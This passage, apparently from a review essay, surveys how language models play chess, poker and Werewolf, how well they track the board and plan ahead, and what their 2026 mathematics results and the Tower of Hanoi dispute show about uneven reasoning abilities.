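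Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had just released. Carlini gave it the heading of an imaginary game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800, followed by the moves so far, and used the model's prediction of the next move as its move. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and produced no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. GPT-4 could not get through a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

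The most likely next move in a game record can be a bad one. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White brings the king out on the second move, which is a terrible move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is about as bad. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and that their opponents often copy them.

Carlini also gave the model several thousand puzzles from Lichess, along with the games they came from. For some positions, a program then found a different sequence of moves that led to the same position. These moves were legal but absurd, and a player might give away the queen for nothing. With these histories, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. Stockfish would hardly be affected, because it evaluates the position rather than the moves that led to it. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations that Carlini offers.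 The model may have taken the strange moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were.

### Contests and ratings, 2025 to 2026

Unlike gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model. It won every round 4–0 in the August 2025 tournament at Game Arena, which Google DeepMind set up with the competition website Kaggle, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Four games are too few to measure strength, so Google based the final ranking on a separate series in which every model played every other. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that each pair played at least 40 games, with text input, no tools and no checking of moves for the models. The estimated human ratings were 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. With a 291-point advantage, o3 should score about 3.4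 out of 4 against Grok 4, so its 4–0 win in the final slightly overstated the difference.

By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings at Game Arena, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026).

A stricter test gave much lower figures. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play by choosing from three actions: view the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. The models could not see earlier moves. A model lost the game if it failed three times to give a valid answer or used ten turns of conversation without moving. The team first had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by breaking these rules. Some models could follow the rules but still could not win. GPT-4o drew 90%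 of its games, which lasted on average almost to the limit of 100 moves per side. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games, and o3 at medium effort won all 30.

The best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each level above that adds about 125 points. A model's rating was the one at which the Elo formula predicts the total score it actually got. At low reasoning effort, o3 was rated 758, only slightly above the average Chess.com player.

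In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an amateur-level version of the Maia chess engine, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, so the result probably describes models from about that time.

Several language models had passed Maia-1100 by November 2026. The public ranking that compares language models with engines whose Lichess ratings are known put Maia-1100 at 1628, and 20 of the entries above it were language models, though some were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

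| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |

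The intervals are wide because games are expensive. One game by Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort cost about $4. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is well within the margin of error, but its lead over gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is not.

### A model from 2023 ahead of one from 2026

It is surprising that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct appears in this list at all, and more so that it ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The 56-point gap is smaller than either model's interval, so the order of the two is not established. But after three years of progress in almost everything else, the newer model should have been clearly ahead.

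Part of the explanation is probably that the older model was trained to continue text, and a chess game in PGN is text that can be continued. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a conversational model from the same family, is at the bottom of the ranking, and more than half of its first attempts at a move were illegal. This suggests that later training for conversation can make a model's knowledge of chess hard to use, but the two models' training data is not public, and one may have seen more chess than the other.

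Chess ability also does not seem to improve automatically as models get better at other things. At high effort, the ratings of OpenAI's models fell from 1430 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to 1072 with GPT-5.2 a month later and 378 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, then rose to 1996 with GPT-6 Astra in September. A program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400 on this scale. GPT-5.5's play could not be distinguished from random play, even though people were using the model to write software at the time.

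Another possibility is that the ranking underrates some of these models. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) is mainly about the researchers' own chess model, but it also reports 32 games that GPT-5.6 Sol played against eight engines. It estimates Sol's rating at 2071, on a scale also tied to Lichess. If that figure is right, Sol is far stronger than the 2023 model.

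### Why ratings differ between tests

Disagreements of this size are common. ChessBench, another public ranking, rated GPT-6 Astra 1531 at high effort and 1745 at extra-high effort on 27 October 2026 (quoted in Pricope, 2026, *RetroChessBench*). The table compares the engine-anchored ranking with other tests.

| Model | Engine-anchored ranking | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1334 | 1686 (Game Arena); 758 at low effort (Kolasani and colleagues) |
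| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 1587 | 2071 (Bhaskar and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 735 | 1822 (Bhaskar and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 2201 (Bhaskar and colleagues) |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1531 (ChessBench) |

Different rating pools explain some of this disagreement but not all of it, because Bhaskar and colleagues agree with the ranking about Gemini 3.1 Pro but differ from it by more than 1,000 points about GPT-5.6 Luna. Something in the test conditions must favor some models over others.

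Kolasani and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time for two models at low effort, again with 30 games against a random opponent. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Condition | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board as a FEN code | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| No list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Board and legal moves supplied, model only has to move | 96.7% | 71.7% |

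FEN is the standard one-line code for a chess position. It describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares, so "3p4" means three empty squares, a black pawn and four more empty squares. In the standard test, o4-mini played better with FEN than with a diagram of chess symbols, which a person would find much easier to read. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with both. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini did much worse. o4-mini scored 13 points higher without the list, but with 30 games that difference could easily be luck.

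Allowing retries after illegal moves can greatly reduce the number of games a model forfeits. If a model proposes an illegal move 2% of the time and the first one loses the game, it will forfeit 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, of games in which it has to make 40 moves. With one retry per move that also fails 2% of the time, the chance of a forfeit falls to about 1.6%. The true figure is probably higher, because a model that has misread a position is likely to misread it again. The engine-anchored ranking allows one retry, and Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts. In the ranking, 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's first attempts were legal, close to the rate in the example, and 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's were.

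Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers, can greatly affect how well the model plays. In the engine-anchored ranking, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort, each based on more than 30 games. But more effort does not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1225 at low effort to 1587 at high effort, then fell to 1495 at extra-high effort.

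Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) complain in *ChessQA* that tests of language models at chess have been ad hoc and narrow. Until the tests use the same conditions, differences of a few hundred points between their results don't show much.

### New puzzles and a human comparison

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because the model only has to find one move and has no opponent. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains 100 previously unpublished positions. Epoch AI generated them by playing six random moves for each side and letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It then used Stockfish at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed, and removed those where the answer was an obvious capture. The model receives each position in FEN, and only the best move counts as correct.

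The highest score by any leading model was below 40% in December 2025. Five human players each tried a random sample of 20 puzzles.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Each player attempted 20 puzzles, so someone who scored 75% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. That would explain why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. The puzzles given to the human players were also slightly harder than the full set, as models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. The best models of late 2025 seem to have been behind good club players on these puzzles. The models at the top of the November 2026 ranking are newer than that result.

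In October 2026 Epoch AI replaced the test with a second version and ran the models again. An outside audit had found that several Claude models often ran out of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) before giving an answer, which the first version counted as a failure. The new version lets a model continue if its answer is cut off, and asks for an immediate move if the model reaches the limit of a million tokens. Scores changed little overall, but Epoch AI no longer shows the old ones because they aren't exactly comparable.

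### Poker and Werewolf

Language models are also well below the best programs at poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against their company's poker program, which they describe as superhuman. They used a statistical method to remove most of the effect of luck. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. A player who folded every hand would lose about 65, and GPT-4o did no better. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136.

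For comparison, a strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against ordinary opposition. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard's program in 2022 by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, about the same rate at which the best language models lost to it. This comparison is rough, because the Slumbot and language model matches were four years apart and GTO Wizard may have changed its program in between.

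The test also doesn't penalize models for predictable play. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this would fold to those raises, but GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never took advantage of the pattern.

Other poker contests compare language models only with one another. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models in late 2025. But TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models struggled with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 had the highest rating.

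In the conversation game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, while the werewolves lie. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's Werewolf ranking in January 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that both models could spot contradictions between what players claimed and how they voted. The ranking includes no human players, so it can't show whether the models are good at Werewolf or only better than other models.

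Some of the losses at poker happened simply because the models misread their cards. Provost and colleagues read GPT-5.3's written reasoning and found that it misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The mistake then affected every later decision in the hand. All the models they tested misread hands in this way.

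### Representing the position

An internal model of chess is a representation, inside a network, of the position on the board and the rules of the game. Whether language models have one involves several questions. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, treats staying consistent with the board and the rules, calculating ahead, and strategic planning as different things to measure. A program that picks legal moves at random, for example, follows the rules perfectly without any plan. Tracking the board is also different from following the rules, since a network could represent the location of every piece and still move its king into check.

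Researchers test whether a network tracks the board by using probes, simple formulas like those McGrath and colleagues used to find human concepts in AlphaZero. For each of the 64 squares, a probe must predict whether it is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece is on it. The network has been given only lists of moves, never a board.

According to *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), Toshniwal and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chess in 2022. They trained networks on move sequences, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal and whether probes could recover the board position from the networks. In 2023 Li and colleagues did something similar with Othello, a simpler game, using a network now known as Othello-GPT. In 2024 Karvonen trained a network on chess records. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), simple probes could read the location of the pieces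 from this network, which also estimated how strong the players were. That estimate of strength lends some support to Carlini's idea that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played worse after absurd moves because it was predicting the moves of weak players.

As with AlphaZero, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The Othello researchers argued that their network did use its internal representation of the board. A later analysis concluded that the network's representation of the game was fragmented, more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single model.

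Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 small chess networks and found little sign that they used the board state that a probe could read from their activations. They had an opponent choose moves that would make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. If the networks relied on the same information as the probe, this should have caused many illegal moves, but it was often less effective than playing at random. When networks trained on the largest sets of games did make an illegal move under this attack, in more than 80% of cases the move was also illegal on the board read by the probe, so the networks contained enough information to reject it.

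Balogh and Jelasity's result is good evidence about the networks they tested, but their probes read only the last layer. A network may use a representation of the board in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last, where it computes its output. The result doesn't rule this out. In Leela's network, Jenner and colleagues found that information about future moves mattered in the middle layers.

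All of these networks are tiny compared with Gemini or Claude and were trained only on games. Outsiders can't probe the internals of the leading commercial models. A reasoning model can also write out the position as it works, so it may track the board partly in that text rather than inside the network. For commercial models, the best available evidence of board tracking is whether their moves are legal.

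### Respecting the rules

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading. In Connect Four, a player can drop a disc into any of the seven columns that still has room, so a program that picks columns at random would make legal moves for most of the game without tracking the board. Balogh and Jelasity report that Vafa and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that a model can predict each next step accurately and still have a completely wrong representation of the world that produces the steps. Vafa and colleagues proposed tests based on whole sequences instead.

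Balogh and Jelasity tested whether chess-playing networks are sound, meaning that they answer every legal sequence of moves with a legal move. To look for a counterexample, they had an opponent choose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. On ordinary games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 networks was sound. The opponent could force an illegal move in at least 97% of games against networks trained on ten million random games.

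A network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess did much better when games began with ten moves taken from the training data, making an illegal move in about 39% of them. When games began with 30 random moves by each side, the figure rose to 86%. The network had mostly learned to stay in familiar positions, where it rarely needed the full rules. Some of the other networks failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

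Walker and Lyons found a similar pattern when they trained networks to read the moves of a game and report the full position after each one, including castling rights and the move counters. Any error made the answer wrong. On human games, networks with about 18 million parameters nearly reached the maximum score. On random legal games of the same length, some designs still did better than others at about 43 million parameters. At the smallest sizes, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which update a running summary after every move.

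The leading models show something similar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested them on three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side. For the least familiar set, a program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. Each model received the position in FEN, so it did not have to track earlier moves.

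Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and three generations of GPT all made illegal moves much more often as the positions became stranger. Without reasoning, the models' moves in the strangest positions were no better than random. Reasoning helped GPT-5, but each extra token of reasoning helped less in strange positions than in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are identical in all three sets.

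The same rules are harder to apply when pieces are scattered at random, because the player to move will often be in check, which makes most moves illegal. A human beginner would also make more illegal moves in such positions, so some of the increase is to be expected from a player who knows the rules but applies them carelessly. The OpenAI models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Claude and Gemini models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. By November 2026, the best models were making legal moves on more than 99% of first attempts in full games, though most of those games began from familiar openings.

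### Planning ahead

A model can find a good move by recognising the type of position, without working out what happens next. To distinguish recognition from calculation, Bhaskar and colleagues asked models for a move and the line of play they expected to follow it. They counted a move as a mistake if Stockfish estimated that it lowered the player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake 82.5% of the time, but its whole line did so only 66.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 81.9% and 65.1%. On 1,000 ordinary positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.0% for the first move and 63.0% for the line.

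The second figure was bound to be lower because a longer line has more chances to go wrong. But about two-thirds of these lines were still correct, which is hard to explain if the models only recognised patterns. The error rate also shows where they lose to engines, because an opponent who calculates accurately will eventually beat a player who makes a serious error in a third of their calculations.

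The reasoning that models write out is weaker evidence. Kelly notes that Gemini's reasoning mentions piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, as a human player's would, and takes this as a sign of strategic thinking. But these terms are common in chess books, and a model could write them without using them to choose its move.

Pricope tested backward planning with retrograde chess problems, in which the solver sees a position and has to work out the moves that led to it, often in an exact number of turns. GPT-6 Astra tried each of 12 problems twice at high effort and without tools, and failed in 22 of the 24 attempts. This failure rate doesn't measure its general ability at retrograde chess, because Pricope chose most of the problems after seeing Astra fail at them. The individual errors are more informative. In one attempt, made with access to code, Astra had to construct a game of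 45 single moves. It found one of 47 and concluded that 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked the bishop's path. Astra had assumed that this would happen in every possible game, but in the actual solution the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn gets there.

Pricope suspects that models struggle with retrograde puzzles because the internet has many of them but few worked explanations. That is plausible but untested. Stockfish couldn't solve these puzzles either, since it only searches forward for strong moves. Specialist programs can solve many of them.

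## What general reasoning is and why language models are called uneven

GPT-6 Astra failed nearly all its attempts at Pricope's retrograde chess problems. But it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Both tasks seem to require reasoning, so reasoning needs a precise definition that separates it from what can be mistaken for it.

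### Reasoning, knowledge and generality

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through several steps that depend on one another. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for puzzles that have a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action must be valid in the state that the earlier actions produced, and the last one must reach the goal. For example, someone who wants 4 litres of water and has a tap, a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug can fill the large jug, pour from it until the small one is full, empty the small one and pour in the 2 litres that remain. If they then refill the large jug and top up the small one from it, 4 litres are left in the large jug. The last step works only because the small jug already holds 2 litres and has room for just 1 more.

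This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of reasoning. A doctor who weighs conflicting symptoms is also reasoning, but no rule determines which of the doctor's steps are valid.

Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* tests models on the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The two facts (92 and 76) are knowledge, and adding them to get 168 takes a small amount of reasoning. A model that had seen this question and its answer during training could repeat 168 from memory without recalling the two facts or adding them. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao guessed that future models would still struggle with such questions unless they wrote out their steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered this one correctly in all 128 attempts without writing out steps, though they needed either ten worked examples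 or several repetitions of the question.

Skill is a dependable ability at one kind of task, and it usually combines memory, knowledge and reasoning. A chess master has memorised openings, knows how to use a rook in the endgame and can calculate a combination. A good result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Generality is competence across many tasks without separate training for each. A system can reason without being general. AlphaZero's search, for example, works through steps that depend on one another, but its chess network can't play Go. A single language model is far more general because it can attempt chess, tax law and the water jug puzzle, but outsiders can't easily tell how much separate training it has had. OpenAI writes that Astra had targeted training for professional environments, so a good score at office work may partly reflect that training.

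### The jagged frontier

Unevenness means large differences in a system's performance across tasks that people would expect to be equally hard. The common word for it, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave 758 management consultants realistic work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On another task, which the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The tasks did not look very different in difficulty, and the consultants could not tell which ones were within the model's abilities.

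Dell'Acqua and colleagues used "jagged" to describe where AI helps people at work. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves. He described the "jagged intelligence" of models that could solve hard mathematical problems but still rank 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

### Mathematics in 2026

The models of 2026 no longer make that mistake, but their successes in mathematics make their weaknesses stand out more. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians checked the construction and wrote it up, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Will Sawin of Princeton then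 improved the result.

In July Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement from 1939 about when a certain type of function can be reversed. Mathematicians disagreed about how much this showed about AI. Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, said he would expect such a result, because there are many polynomials to check and machines can check them easily. Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. If Tao is right, the model must have had some way of narrowing the search.

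On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, called them the two big open problems of the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). A typical linear programming problem is to find how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit, given limits on labour and materials. The efficient algorithms known before needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits. One of OpenAI's solutions is a strongly polynomial algorithm, an efficient one that doesn't need more steps when the numbers have more digits.

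The limits in a linear program define a many-sided solid, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved, held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners. The widely used simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner, so in some cases every path it can take is extremely long. The new algorithm presumably works differently.

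AI systems also showed some clear limits in the same year. In June the First Proof project gave four of them ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, so no answers could be in the training data. Gulf News' *Elite maths trial shows AI still falls short of top human problem-solvers* reports that anonymous experts in each field judged the answers. Castelvecchi's (2026) *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* reports that the best system scored 6 out of 10. The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage, because each problem came from somebody who had already solved it, and few mathematicians could have solved all ten. It is also out of date, as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

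The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows a more recent limit. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions. Raising the record from 28 to 29 took mathematicians 18 years. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days, as Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports. By November the record was 32. But *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, reports that these searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and if there is none, no list of record curves can prove it.

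An earlier project showed a similar pattern. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team needed a day or two, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields.

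### Reading GPT-6 Astra's scores

Astra's results outside mathematics vary widely. For each test, OpenAI reports Astra's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and for some tests it also lists the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | advanced mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 96.0% | 93.7% |
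| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | automating business processes | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | biology | 37.1% | no score, as it refuses most of the questions |

Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, so Astra's scores don't show that it is more than twice as good at mathematics as at business processes. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, but Astra scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second because the second is harder. To show that Astra is uneven, someone would also have to measure how well people do on the same tests.

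GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by ten points on AutomationBench but trails it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam. If a single general ability determined every score, the same model should lead on both. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* describes these as two of the few fair comparisons between the models, since the two companies rarely test under identical conditions.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

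Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suggested in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that the reasoning of such models breaks down completely once a problem is complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

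The player has to move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before moving the largest disk, and then move them all again on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023. The individual moves don't get harder as disks are added. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of a different disk.

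The models had to write out every move without using tools. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per puzzle size, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked each move with a simulator. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Around that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the instructions made no real difference. The team concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

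The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that even the new reasoning models failed to reason reliably beyond the kinds of examples they were trained on.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment instead. Writing out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, at roughly ten per move, which is more than the limit. The River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a boat, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

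Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, and Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. Marcus dismissed the reply for this reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the unsolvable puzzles were a real mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version of their paper, along with all Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan repeated part of the experiment and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without reasoning about them. This explains why the amount of reasoning fell. It could also explain why, in Apple's data, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks but only after more than 100 moves with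 ten. Chan adds that a person faced with 1,023 moves would also write a program.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the failures began well within the token limit. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves. They had excluded tools because they wanted to test understanding, just as a teacher bans software from a calculus exam.

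The sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, regardless of the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right in the Tower of Hanoi would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks but only 8% of the time with eight, because the larger puzzle takes more moves. Utsho and colleagues report sharp collapses on nine puzzles in tests that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and they treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching rather than real reasoning. But their formula for compounding errors predicts such a fall for any model that makes occasional mistakes.

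If slips are the problem, correcting them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned only the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

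If a model is right with probability p, and its errors are independent and all take the same form, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of finishing.

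Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used a similar system on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue pieces must swap places along a line. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved every puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour, none with 15 and 96% of those with 16. The puzzle with 15 contained a position in which the model chose wrongly more than half the time, so extra votes didn't correct the error. When the model instead planned eight moves ahead and the system combined overlapping plans, the system solved all the puzzles with 15 pieces of each colour and 80% of those with 17.

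Apple's finding still shows that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in one go, even when they could describe them correctly. This is a weakness in any system that has to work without tools or checks, but it doesn't show a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Such a barrier would be hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026.

### Why abilities are uneven

The simplest explanation for this unevenness is the amount of training data for each task. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude handled 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi better than 11 moves of River Crossing because the internet has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If this explanation is right, models should play chess well in common openings and worse in strange positions, which is what Pleiss and colleagues found. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models became much worse at chess for a time,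 unless the company had changed how much chess it trained them on. A model also couldn't have copied a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because none existed, although the techniques needed for one may have been in its training data.

Reinforcement learning is another way to improve a model, but it requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can run code or check a proof much more easily than anyone can judge a wedding plan. Karpathy argued in 2025 that this is a main cause of jaggedness, because models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can verify. Checking also helps after training. For example, Alpöge and Howell asked Claude for a curve and 30 independent points on it, which a computer can test.

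Results in 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* observes that AI succeeded first in mathematics and then in theoretical computer science, while its results in physics, which depends on experiments, are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

Chess seems to be a counterexample, because its results are as easy to check as any. If checkable rewards were enough, language models should play superbly. The explanation therefore holds only if developers have used these rewards much more for mathematics and code, which customers pay for, than for chess. This is plausible, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it.

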